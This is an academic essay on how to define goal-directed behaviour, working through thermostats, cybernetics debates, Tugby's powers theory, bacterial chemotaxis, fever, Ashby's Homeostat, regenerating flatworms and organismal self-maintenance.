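Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal, and a system can receive these even when it fails. In one of their examples, a machine steers toward a moving light but turns too far at each correction, so it swings wider and wider and misses the light.

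Suppose a room's controller can both heat and cool, and once an hour it changes the temperature by 2.5 times the error. If the dial is set to 20 °C and the room starts at 19 °C, the next readings are 21.5, 17.75, 23.4 and 14.9. The temperature never settles, but every correction is toward 20, so an observer could find the goal by noting the temperature at which the corrections switch between heating and cooling. Strictly, the 1943 definition of teleological behaviour excludes even this case, because it requires negative feedback and, according to the paper, badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies.

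Absent targets cause more trouble for the definitions. A heat-seeking missile steers by the angle between its heading and a source of heat. In an empty sky, it has no angle to measure and so no error to correct. People also look for things that have never existed, such as a chemical element that isn't there to discover. Tugby cites Nissen and Garson for the argument that no negative-feedback system could be plastic and persistent toward such a target, because its input has to come from the target.

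That argument takes "signals from the goal" too literally. Someone looking for lost keys sees that they are not in the drawer and tries a coat pocket. The signal that redirects the search comes from the drawer, and it would be the same if the keys had been destroyed. A system can therefore use feedback to search for an absent thing, as long as something inside the system determines what would count as finding it. An observer who sees only the behaviour may not be able to tell what would count.

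### Taylor against Rosenblueth and Wiener

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 definitions. The 1943 paper defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object "behaves" whenever something near it moves. It described a goal as a "correlation" with another object or event without explaining the word. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

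In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic seemed to object to almost everything they had written. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls guided it instead of a driver. On Tugby's reading, they also thought that an observer can test a guess about a system's goal by putting the system in different situations. If the man crosses the road and the car swerves after him, that supports the guess that its goal is to hit him.

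This answer works well for a machine whose target is present, but it is less helpful if the man left town yesterday and the car is driving up and down empty streets. Tugby traces the objection about missing goals to Taylor's rejoinder. Taylor's own account of purpose relied on beliefs and desires, which can be about absent things, but few people would say a torpedo has either.

In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) judged that Taylor and the other critics objected mainly to treating systems as black boxes and to the word "teleological". Both sides accepted the concept of feedback, more or less on intuition. The problem of unreached goals supports this reading, since it arises for anyone who defines goals by outward behaviour, whether or not feedback produces that behaviour.

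### The cat at the mousehole

The cat comes from a 1963 book by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, which Tugby discusses at length. The cat would crouch in the same way if it were waiting for a bird, a problem Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals. Part of the difficulty is that an observer lacks evidence of which animal the cat is waiting for. The problem is worse for a definition based on behaviour, because if the cat's goal consists in what it does, and what it does fits both animals, then there is no fact about which one it is waiting for.

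The natural repair is to define the goal by what the cat would do. Its crouching is directed toward catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch any mouse that appeared, using persistent means such as chasing it if it ran. This definition contains no purposive word such as "goal" or "intention", and it also covers a thermostat that nobody has ever switched on. Nagel himself sometimes used conditionals of this kind. He said that if there had been more or less water in the blood, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have acted differently.

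But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared within reach, so by the same formula its crouching is directed toward cream.

### Counterexamples to the repaired definition

Tugby's main contribution is to connect this problem with a later debate about dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility and solubility. Some philosophers hoped to define a fragile thing as one that would break if struck. From the 1990s, critics produced several kinds of counterexample, and Tugby shows that similar cases had already appeared in the debate about goals.

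In one kind of counterexample, the test itself removes the disposition. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Likewise, a cat may be waiting for a mouse, but just as the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers it some salmon, which it much prefers. The cat forgets the mouse, so the definition wrongly implies that it was not waiting for one. Nissen described a similar case, in which a person wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

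Tugby adapts David Lewis's remedy for dispositions to say that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough. The salmon changes those properties, so it no longer counts against the definition. But someone has to specify which properties the cat must keep. The obvious one is its desire for a mouse, but naming that would put a purposive term back into the definition. Describing the cat's brain state instead might avoid this, but a scientist would first have to find out which state to describe.

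Lewis's remedy does not work when the interference comes from outside. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium's intrinsic properties. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. Tugby explains this case similarly, suggesting that the prey may cast unusual shadows that disorient the bird. The bird keeps all its internal properties and is trying to kill, but it would probably fail if prey appeared.

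The definition also gives the bird a goal that it does not have. If prey appeared, the bird would generally pursue it persistently and wound it, so the definition makes wounding its goal. The definition makes the same mistake with the room whose thermometer reads two degrees low, which reliably reaches 22 °C with the dial at 20. Lewis's own example of a false positive was a foam dish that is not fragile, but if someone struck it, the noise would annoy a person nearby so much that he would tear it apart. The cat is also a false positive, because it would behave as if it had been waiting for cream all along.

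A weaker definition might require success only in a suitable proportion of cases, as Manley and Wasserman have proposed for dispositions. This would deal with the salmon, which owners rarely offer at the critical moment, but not the cream, which the cat would drink nearly every time. It would deal with the bird only if the proportion were very low, because the bird usually only wounds its prey. The proportion is also hard to choose, since a goalkeeper who saves one penalty in five is trying to save all of them.

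### Excluding obstacles

In all these cases, something seems to get in the way. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield therefore considered adding a condition to the definition that the behaviour would have reached the outcome if there had been no obstacles and nothing essential had been missing.

Tugby argues that this condition is hard to spell out without making the definition circular or trivial, though he does not claim to prove it impossible. A complete list of obstacles to catching a mouse would be endless, since it would have to include earthquakes, a sudden cramp, a dog in the next room and so on. The alternative is to define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome. The definition then requires only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat. A stone on a roof would also land on the mouse below if nothing prevented it and nothing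 essential were missing.

Replacing "no obstacles" with "ideal conditions" does not help. Tugby uses another of Scheffler's animal examples, a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. If someone opens the door and the air outside is freezing, the dog may decide to stay in. Conditions are ideal only relative to a goal, so to call the cold less than ideal, one must already know that the dog's goal was to get out.

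### Listing the disturbances in advance

Engineers also have to deal with obstacles, and they do so by listing the conditions under which a system must work, without defining "obstacle" in general. For example, a specification might require the heated room to settle at 20 °C at every steady outdoor temperature from −10 to 10 °C, with h = 1 and the electricity on. Tugby does not make this comparison, but such a list appears to avoid both halves of his dilemma.

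A range covers infinitely many conditions in a few words, so the list can be finite. The list describes the conditions without mentioning whether the room reaches 20 °C, so the claim can be false and is therefore not trivial. A controller with integral action meets the specification if its heater supplies up to 30 units. If the heater supplies at most 25 units, the room settles at only 15 °C when it is −10 °C outdoors.

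This approach also allows a system to have a goal it fails to reach. On a night at −25 °C, the 30-unit heater can warm the room only to 5 °C. But the room would reach 20 °C under any of the listed conditions, so 20 °C is still the goal that night.

The observer must choose the list without looking at the results. Otherwise the definition becomes trivial again, because one could list exactly the conditions in which a system reaches some outcome and call that outcome its goal. The stone on the roof would then have the goal of hitting the mouse, if the list contained only one particular gust of wind. Nagel's formal definition includes something like a list, the range of variations for which a system can compensate. But he used this range to measure how strongly a system is organised toward a goal, and an observer has to discover the range by studying the system.

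The price of the engineers' method is that the goal depends on the list, as the cat shows.

| Listed conditions | What the cat would do | Goal relative to the list |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse appears, with no other food nearby | Catch the mouse | A mouse |
| A bowl of cream appears, with no mouse | Drink the cream | Cream |
| A mouse appears and the owner offers salmon | Eat the salmon | Salmon |

None of these lists of conditions mentions a goal, and each gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on which list is used. An engineer can accept this because the client chooses the goal and the conditions together and wants to know only whether the system meets the requirement. But someone who asks what the cat is waiting for wants a single answer, and anyone who picks the first row has probably already decided that the cat is waiting for a mouse.

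Considering only the conditions that the cat usually encounters gives the right answer if mice often come out of the hole and cream seldom appears. But if the owner decided to put out cream every afternoon from now on, the usual conditions would change before the cat knew about it. By this definition, the cat's goal would change too, even though nothing in the cat had changed.

A list of outside conditions also cannot help with a bird whose aim is poor in any light. We would have to consider how the bird would behave after a repair, but different adjustments to its aim would make it kill, wound or miss altogether, and there is no written requirement for the bird to show which adjustment is right. An engineer who finds the room at 22 °C knows which repair to make, because the requirement is written down and a good thermometer can measure the temperature.

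It may be better to ask what would make the cat stop waiting. Kenton and colleagues used a similar idea when they changed the consequences of the choices made by the mouse in their example and checked whether it adapted. If the cat learned that mice no longer used the hole, it would presumably leave. If it learned that there was no cream in the house, it would presumably stay. This distinguishes waiting for a mouse from waiting for cream, even when neither appears. But the test works only for a system that can learn, and it still depends on what the cat would do, so a piece of salmon offered at the wrong moment could change the result too.

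### A representation of the goal

Another reply puts the goal inside the system. In the version that Tugby attributes to Adams and Faber, a feedback system receives its signals from an internal representation of the target, not from the target itself. A thermostat's representation might be the position of its dial. This view is close to defining a goal as a reference, and it gives the right answer for the room with the unplugged heater. If something in the cat's brain represents a mouse, the cat is waiting for a mouse, however it would respond to salmon or cream.

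The reply even works for targets that cannot exist. Suppose a computer program checks each even number from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It continues past 8, for example, because 8 = 3 + 5. Most mathematicians believe that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. If they are right, the program will never stop, and it is hard to make sense of what it would do if it met an exception, because no exception could exist. But the test written in the code still determines what the program is looking for.

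Tugby objects that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything. The theory is supposed to make the goal a property of the machine itself, so it is not enough that people can read the dial. He suggests that real representation may require intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about things. Philosophers often regard intentionality as a mark of the mind, and a thermostat has no mind. Intentionality may also itself involve purpose, in which case the theory would not have explained purpose in other terms.

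The number-checking program weakens the claim that only a mind can have an inner target, since it has no mind but contains a definite test. It is harder to say what a thermostat's inner target represents. Suppose the dial sets a reference of 2 volts and the thermometer is supposed to produce a tenth of a volt per degree Celsius. A faulty thermometer produces 2 volts at 22 °C, so the room settles there. The circuit works the same way whether the reference represents 20 °C or 22 °C. To say that it represents 20 °C, one has to say what the thermometer is supposed to do, and that seems to depend on what its makers intended. A similar question arises for anyone who searches a neural network for a representation of its goal.

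### Goals as powers

Tugby's own solution is to stop trying to define goals in terms of anything else. A cube of salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. Philosophers who believe in powers hold that solubility is a real property of the salt, directed by its nature toward dissolving. On their view, the salt would dissolve in water because it is soluble, whereas on the earlier definitions, being soluble just means that it would dissolve. Tugby proposes that a complex system has a goal when it has a plastic and persistent power, and that the goal is whatever the power is directed toward. Ehring's bird can then have the power to kill even though it regularly fails, as long as it has the right anatomy and psychology.

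He mainly argues by asking what makes it true that the dog in the cave would leave if someone opened the door. If it is true because the dog has the goal of leaving, then the goal explains what the dog would do and cannot be defined by it. This challenge is serious in the dog's case but weaker in the case of a thermostat, where the circuit, the thermometer and the heater explain why the room would warm up, and an engineer can describe all three without mentioning a goal.

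It is also unclear how the theory picks out the cat's goal. While the cat crouches, it has the power to catch mice, catch birds and drink cream. Tugby distinguishes latent powers from active ones, as in a missile before and after launch. He also says that a benevolent doctor has no immediate power to murder, though she could acquire one if her character changed. So he could say that only the power to catch mice is active in the cat. But the most natural explanation of why that power is active is that the cat wants a mouse, which is the fact that needed explaining.

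Tugby acknowledges that impossible goals are a further difficulty. Ehring imagined a man named Smith who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith has a goal, but it seems odd to say that he has a power to do what physics forbids. Tugby suggests that properties exist as abstract objects even if nothing in a world like ours could ever have them, so a power can be directed toward one of them. Readers who do not already believe in such objects may be reluctant to accept them for this purpose. The suggestion also does not cover logically impossible goals, such as proving a false conjecture, and Tugby leaves open whether anyone can really have such a goal.

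He considers saying that impossible goals occur only in intentional action and need no power behind them. That would cover Smith, but not the number-checking program, which has no intentions. One could reply that the search is the programmer's goal, but the theory was meant to attribute goals to machines independently of their designers' intentions.

Critics of a related theory of powers, which treats being directed toward an end as a basic, unexplained fact, complain that this directedness is no easier to understand than a disposition. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, tries to define a kind of goal-directedness that mainstream physicalists would probably say does not exist, and Tugby's powers look like a candidate. Tugby's theory also doesn't make it easier for an observer to identify a system's goal. He treats behaviour, and facts about what a system would do, as evidence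 of its goal, so someone who accepts his theory still has to release a mouse or put down some cream to find out what the cat is waiting for.

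## Do living things have goals that no fixed target describes?

The cat at the mousehole was presumably waiting for one kind of thing, even if no one could define that kind. Other cases are harder to describe with a single target. An organism may hold one quantity steady but benefit from something else, or the level it maintains may change with the season or with illness. Some philosophers also argue that an organism, unlike a thermostat, produces the standard by which its own states count as good or bad.

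### How a bacterium climbs

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. It swims at about 0.03 millimetres per second (Gore, *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*). When the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises along its path, the bacterium tumbles less often. Runs toward the attractant therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium drifts toward the source, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

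*E. coli* changes its tumbling rate in response to changes in concentration. Gore points out that the obvious alternative, a tumbling rate that depends directly on the concentration, would work only over a narrow range. When an attractant is spread evenly through the water, tumbling becomes rarer at first and then returns to its original rate, according to *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023). Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* reports that this return, called adaptation, holds over more than five orders of magnitude of concentration.

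The mechanism is a chemical version of integral action. Receptors on the cell activate an enzyme, and the enzyme's activity causes tumbling. Attractant lowers the activity. A protein called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which raises the activity again, and another called CheB removes them, mainly from active receptors. A simplified model has three quantities: the activity a, the amount of methylation m, and the logarithm L of the attractant's concentration, on a suitable scale. Then

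a = m − L, and m' = R − B·a,

where R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups and B measures how strongly CheB removes them. Methylation stops changing only when a = R/B, whatever the value of L. With R = 1 and B = 2, the activity always returns to 0.5. If someone adds enough attractant to raise L by 0.3, the activity drops to 0.2, and methylation then rises by 0.3 to restore it.

*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) proved that the standard model of this network contains integral control, and argued that adaptation could not be both exact and robust without some form of it. This explained an experiment reported in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (Alon, Surette and colleagues, 1999), in which changing the amounts of the proteins in the cell strongly affected its steady behaviour and the time it needed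 to adapt, but not the precision of adaptation. In the model, likewise, raising R from 1 to 1.2 moves the steady activity from 0.5 to 0.6, and the cell then returns to 0.6 after every disturbance.

The value 0.5 is therefore an unusual reference, because it is a ratio of two reaction rates and no separate signal in the cell corresponds to a thermostat's dial.

The bacterium climbs only because it fails to hold the activity at this value. If it swims uphill so that L rises by 0.2 per second, methylation lags behind and the activity settles at (R − 0.2)/B = 0.4. On the way down it settles at 0.6. If tumbling is proportional to activity, and runs last one second on average at 0.5, they last 1.25 seconds uphill and 0.83 seconds downhill. At Gore's speed, the bacterium covers about 37 thousandths of a millimetre per run uphill and 25 downhill. If both enzymes were ten times as fast, so that R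 = 10 and B = 20, the activities would be 0.49 and 0.51 and the uphill drift would nearly disappear, so in this model the bacterium climbs less well when it regulates its activity more closely.

If a system's goal is its reference, then the bacterium's goal is an activity of 0.5, and swimming toward food interferes with that goal. The criteria of plasticity and persistence give a more sensible answer, that the goal is to reach food, because bacteria gather near the source from many starting points. A defender of the reference definition can reply that the inner loop and the whole bacterium are different systems with different goals. That seems right, but then the cell contains no reference for the whole bacterium's goal.

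### How exact the adaptation is

"Perfect adaptation" is an idealisation. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, attached bacteria to a glass slip, washed attractant over them and followed the activity with fluorescent tags. They defined precision as 1 minus the activity that was not recovered, measured as a fraction of the response to a saturating dose. Precision fell as the concentration rose for every attractant they tested. The probable reason is that each receptor has only four or five places for a methyl group, and methylation cannot rise once these are full. Similarly, a heater with integral action cannot correct any remaining error once it reaches full power.

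Aspartate was the exception in producing high precision, and adaptation to serine and cysteine became poor at high concentrations. Precision also differs widely between cells, which an average does not show. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports that after a saturating dose of an aspartate-like chemical, the standard deviation of precision across single cells was 40 per cent of the mean.

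Neumann and colleagues then simulated 4,000 cells climbing toward a peak of attractant for 2,000 seconds. Reducing the precision to about 60 per cent hardly slowed the climb, but it spread the cells more widely around the peak. Below about 60 per cent, cells swam almost without tumbling and could barely follow a gradient. Real bacteria can also climb without a working regulator. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes strains without CheR that regained part of their chemotaxis over generations of selection, although their activity still did not adapt within minutes of a stimulus. Climbing apparently requires activity to be within the working range of the cell's motors, and cells usually keep it there by holding it at one value.

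The attractant is also not the same as food. Bacteria cannot digest the aspartate-like chemical used in these experiments, but they swim toward it anyway. They also swim toward serine, although Neumann and colleagues found that serine concentrations above 0.1 millimoles per litre slowed their growth in a sparse medium. Adaptation to serine deteriorates at about the same concentrations, and the researchers speculate that evolution may have favoured this failure because it keeps bacteria from gathering where serine harms them. An engineer who knew only the control loop's reference would have considered the failure a fault.

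*Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* argues that adaptations are indispensable but are not the objective, which is to maintain a biological function while conditions change.

### Plankton that track light

The philosopher Larry Wright used freshwater plankton to distinguish a behaviour's goal from its function. The plankton move up and down during the day, and Wright claimed that the goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, since an experimenter can make them move by using lamps. He thought the function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

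Okasha corrects the biology, saying that light is the main cue but that the plankton probably benefit from moving because it helps them avoid predators. This doesn't affect Wright's main point that the cue for a behaviour and its benefit can be different things that merely occur together. For example, a lamp would still send the plankton down in a tank with no fish to avoid.

Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of the goal, but Okasha disagrees. If a behaviour leads to a goal, and the goal leads to some advantage, then the goal also contributes to survival and can itself be called the function. Which link in the chain is called the function is partly a matter of convention. This reply does not work for the plankton, because dim light does not cause safety, and both result from depth.

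A control theorist can accept all of this and still say that the plankton's goal is constant light, regardless of how it benefits them. Bedau makes value a condition of having a goal, so he would have to bring in the benefit of avoiding predators. The plankton are a counterexample only for someone who expects the goal to explain why the behaviour exists.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisms in general, not only plankton, start and stop their actions in response to markers, which are reliable signs of the conditions that matter. For example, blood must clot after an injury, but the platelets that start the clot respond to GPO, a short sequence of amino acids that reliably marks injury, rather than to the injury itself. Because markers do not always match the conditions they signal, organisms make mistakes, which other organisms can exploit by mimicry.

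In a room with a faulty thermometer, the reading is a marker of the temperature, and a householder decided that it should indicate this. Nobody decided what GPO should indicate to platelets. If platelets respond to GPO where no vessel has broken, they do what their chemistry makes them do, and calling the response a mistake presupposes a standard that the chemistry does not supply. Hill and colleagues include such a standard in their description of goal-directed action, which must occur when it is required and not at other times. Their account explains why the regulated quantity so often differs from the goal, but not what makes the action required.

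### Fever and winter weight

A patient with influenza may shiver at 38 °C, while a runner at the same temperature sweats. In a fever, chemical signals from the immune system raise the reference temperature that the brain defends. If the reference is 39.5 °C, a body at 38 °C is 1.5 degrees too cold. When the infection passes and the reference drops back to 37 °C, a body still at 38 °C is a degree too warm, and the patient sweats.

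Lizards can develop a fever without shivering, since they warm themselves mostly by choosing where to sit. In the 1970s, the physiologist Matthew Kluger and his colleagues infected desert iguanas with bacteria and found that the animals moved to warmer places and raised their body temperature about two degrees above normal. Infected iguanas were more likely to survive when kept at fever temperatures than at lower ones. The lizards reach the higher temperature differently from people, which suggests that the reference temperature itself has changed.

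The hierarchy proposed by Powers and colleagues, in which one loop sets the reference of another, accounts for fever well. Let the reference temperature be r = 37 + s, where s is the strength of the immune signal in degrees Celsius. An outer loop compares the level of infection with zero and raises s while any infection remains. The temperature target varies, but the outer loop's target stays fixed. An injection of dead bacteria also causes a fever, so the outer loop too relies on a marker of infection.

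Seasonal weight fits the hierarchy less well. Siberian hamsters lose a third or more of their weight as the days shorten, even with unlimited food. If an experimenter starves one for a while in autumn and then feeds it freely, it regains only enough to reach the weight appropriate to the date, which is lower than its old weight. For example, if the reference falls by 1 gram a week from 45 grams, a hamster starved down to 34 grams by the fifth week will rise toward 40 when fed again, then decline along with the reference. The biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky called such controlled change of a set-point rheostasis, to distinguish it from homeostasis.

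Day length sets the reference for the hamster's weight, but the weight has no effect on day length, so no outer loop is correcting an error in day length. Conant and Ashby would call this cause-controlled regulation, like the heater with a thermometer outside the window. One could add an outer loop whose target is surviving the winter, but in September the hamster cannot measure how the winter will go. The schedule benefits the hamster because past winters followed short days, and again the animal does not measure the benefit.

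A hierarchy also needs something at the top. In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, Powers proposed that heredity fixes the references for a few intrinsic variables. When these variables stay away from their references for long, the organism randomly changes the loops below until the error shrinks.

### Ultrastability

Powers's proposal resembles an earlier idea of Ashby's, which Asaro describes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* as a rule for a machine that has to keep certain essential variables within limits. When one of them leaves its limits, the machine randomly varies other quantities it controls until the essential variables return. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

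Ashby demonstrated it with the Homeostat, which he built in 1948 from four connected units. Each unit had a needle whose position determined the current that the unit sent to the others. If a needle strayed too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection, the needles swung away from the centre, the switches began to step, and the machine eventually settled with new settings that compensated for the reversal.

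Suppose it is 0 °C outside the heated room and somebody wires a heat pump backwards, so that it cools the room when the controller calls for heat. An ordinary thermostat would keep making the room colder, as it did when a cooler replaced the heater. Suppose the controller also has a second mechanism, which picks a new K at random from −9, −4, 4 and 9 whenever the temperature is outside 12 to 24 °C and moving further away. A negative K cancels the wiring mistake, and the room settles at 16 °C with K = −4 or at 18 °C with K = −9. Half of the choices work, so the mechanism needs two picks on average. Unlike the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues declined to call an agent, this controller adapts when its actions start to have the opposite effect.

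Ultrastability lets the rule for action change freely, but the limits of 12 and 24 °C stay fixed. A body with ultrastable temperature control would respond to a fever above its upper limit by changing its settings to end the fever. To allow for fever, the body would have to move the limits themselves, which Ashby's mechanism does not do.

### Worms that grow a second head

Growing bodies seem to aim at a shape. In the 1890s the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller larva. Planarians, small flatworms, do something similar throughout their lives. A piece cut from the middle of one grows a head at the front and a tail at the back, then stops.

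The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues changed how planarians regenerate without changing any genes. In an experiment that Durant and colleagues published in 2017, they cut pieces from the worms and soaked them for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. They then returned the pieces to plain water. About a quarter grew into worms with a head at each end, and most of the rest looked normal.

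The treatment had also altered the worms that looked normal. When the researchers cut those worms again weeks later, in water without octanol, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads, and further rounds of cutting gave the same proportion. The worms' tissues looked ordinary under the microscope, and so did their stem cells and the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail, but the pattern of electrical voltage across their cells was different. When the researchers altered the voltage with another drug, later pieces went back to growing a single head.

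Levin interprets such results as rewriting a stored target shape. The experiment supports part of this, since a brief intervention changed what the worm would regrow, the change lasted after the chemical had gone, and a second intervention reversed it. But if the stored target were "two heads", the worms should grow two heads every time, and they did so in only a quarter of cases. If the intervention left the tissue close to a tipping point between two stable patterns, that would explain the proportion without a stored target. The pendulum between two electromagnets also comes to rest in a different place when someone moves a switch. To show that the tissue compares itself with a target, researchers would have to find where the comparison takes place.

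### Mayr's program

Ernst Mayr explained goal-directedness by a program, which stays the same while the target changes. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) quotes his 1974 definition of a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Mayr chiefly meant a set of instructions in DNA, produced by natural selection. Such a program can contain a schedule, so Mayr's account can explain the hamster's autumn weight loss as easily as a constant weight. He thought feedback makes a process more precise, but that the process is goal-directed because a program starts and guides it.

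The planarians are hard to reconcile with this view because worms with the same genes regrew different bodies, so the genes alone do not fix the end point. Mayr could say that the voltage pattern is part of an "open" program, his term for one that acquired information can modify. Learned birdsong is a more natural example of an open program. Hill and colleagues describe young birds practising their song against a standard of correctness, and such a standard can come from an adult bird instead of the young bird's genes.

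Nagel found the notion of an open program obscure. Okasha objects more specifically that a program is supposed to initiate the process it guides, whereas modern genetics shows that the activity of genes often depends on outside triggers, so the genome reacts at least as much as it directs. If the program may also include voltage patterns, teachers and the weather, then "program" means everything that influences the outcome, and even a marble would count as following a program.

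### Serving an end and having one

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it. Its sensors and rudder form a feedback loop, but the torpedo has nothing at stake in hitting the ship, and is destroyed when it does. Jonas argued that sensing and moving are not enough to give something a purpose of its own, however tightly a designer connects them. An animal also has needs and feels them, because it must keep taking in matter and energy or die. Its perceptions and movements matter to it because of those needs.

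Nahas traces the same distinction back at least to Immanuel Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it. An organism seems to have intrinsic purposes, since it grows, repairs itself and reproduces by its own activity. Nahas argues that cybernetics, and later Mayr's teleonomy, blurred this difference by treating organisms as a kind of artifact.

Jonas appeals to felt need, but it is unclear whether a bacterium or a flatworm feels anything, and both seem to have goals if any simple organism does. Later writers therefore kept his emphasis on precarious existence but tried to replace feeling with a fact about how organisms are organised.

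Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana described a living cell as a system that continually produces the parts that produce it, including its own boundary. At first they held that biology could do without purpose, but in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, Varela accepted that self-production gives an organism a purpose of its own. Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2005 that self-production is all or nothing. A starving cell and a well-fed one both produce themselves until they die, so self-production alone doesn't make one state better than the other. He added the requirement of adaptivity, meaning that the organism must be able to detect when it is drifting toward the limit of what it can survive and act to turn back.

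In 2017, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich described this circular dependence more precisely. Each part of an organism constrains a flow of matter or energy and depends on other parts for its upkeep. Blood vessels, for example, channel blood, which feeds the cells that repair the vessels. On their view, an organism's activity has a goal because it helps maintain the conditions it depends on. By contrast, the heating that a thermostat controls does not repair the thermostat's thermometer.

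In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that returning to a preferred state is not enough to establish agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, while the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. They define goal-directedness as maintenance biased toward viability, and reserve "agency" for systems that also adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. They define an open-ended system as one in which even the norms can change, because the organism rebuilds the variables, measurements and effectors that determine what will count as viable later.

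These accounts give Hill and colleagues the standard they need. By that standard, clotting inside an intact vessel is a mistake because it endangers the body that makes the platelets. The accounts also exclude the marble without counting its variables. But a control theorist can express much of the idea in familiar terms by defining the target as the set of all states from which the organism can stay alive. The references for temperature and weight can then change within this set, and fever is a change of reference that helps the animal stay in it. The organism still determines the set's boundaries, which is Jonas's point, but the goal is again a set of acceptable states.

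### The octopus and the seal pup

Many organisms act in ways that take them out of the set of states in which they survive. A female octopus guards her eggs, stops eating, and usually dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 the biologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, two small glands near the eyes, from females that had already laid. They abandoned their eggs, began to feed again and lived much longer. So the octopus could live longer after laying, but a normally functioning part of her body prevents it. If her goal is to stay in the states in which she survives, we have to treat the glands as a defect that the surgery corrected.

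Play raises a different difficulty, since its risks are immediate and any benefit comes later. Robert Harcourt saw sea lions kill 26 South American fur seal pups. Twenty-two of them had been playing at the time, although pups spent only about 6 per cent of their time playing.

| Proposed goal | Brooding octopus | Playing seal pup |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set by a higher loop | Brooding lowers the reference for food | Needs a loop for play, with an unknown variable |
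| Essential variables within limits | Starvation should trigger a search for new behaviour, but she goes on fasting | Nothing is out of limits, so nothing should happen |
| End point of a genetic program | Included in the program | Included in the program |
| States in which the organism survives | She defeats her own goal | The pup takes a risk for no present gain |

Mayr's view fits both animals, but it would also have fitted an octopus that ate and a pup that slept, unless somebody could read the program. Ashby's view fits play worst. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared Ashby's Homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when someone disturbs it.

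Defenders of self-maintenance have a reply to the octopus example. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2011 that the organisation being maintained can extend across generations, so that parent and offspring belong to one system. Brooding then maintains the system even though it kills the mother. Nahas prefers to say that an agent pursues a way of life, which it realises through many activities over its whole life cycle. For a female octopus, that way of life includes dying while brooding her eggs. He thinks theories of self-maintenance explain how purpose is physically possible but account for too little of the variety of things organisms pursue.

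Both answers redefine success after the animal has acted. Explaining why a worker bee dies after stinging requires a still larger system, the hive, and a biologist who is free to enlarge the system can find a purpose for almost any death. The lists of conditions that an observer draws up after the results are in had the same fault. Okasha reports that biologists more often describe the organism's overall goal as survival and reproduction, or maximum fitness. This covers the octopus with a single rule fixed in advance. But an octopus doesn't measure how many of her young will breed, so no loop in her regulates fitness. Like the plankton's safety from predators, fitness explains only why the behaviour evolved.

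Exploration can have a fixed target if the target concerns the animal's own learning. Around 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would repeatedly take apart mechanical puzzles without any food reward. Suppose a monkey's first attempt at a puzzle supplies 1 unit of novelty, each later attempt supplies half as much as the one before, and the monkey continues as long as the next attempt will supply at least 0.3. It turns to another puzzle after two attempts, because a third would supply only 0.25. The threshold of 0.3 never changes, but no arrangement of latches and hooks is the monkey's goal, because each attempt at a puzzle reduces the novelty of the next. A target of this kind may explain some play, but that remains a guess until someone can measure novelty without using the animal's interest as the measure.

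### When the target may move freely

With enough freedom to move the reference, an observer can fit anything. The heated room with K = 4 and 0 °C outdoors follows T' = 4(r − T) − T. Given any smooth record of the temperature, one can solve for the reference at each moment:

r = T + (T' + T)/4.

A room with no heater cools at the rate T' = −T, and the formula gives r = T. The room behaves exactly like one whose thermostat is always set to the present temperature. The formula therefore assigns it a goal of 20 °C, then 15, then 10, and the room meets each goal exactly. Similarly, an unrestricted cost function can fit any behaviour.

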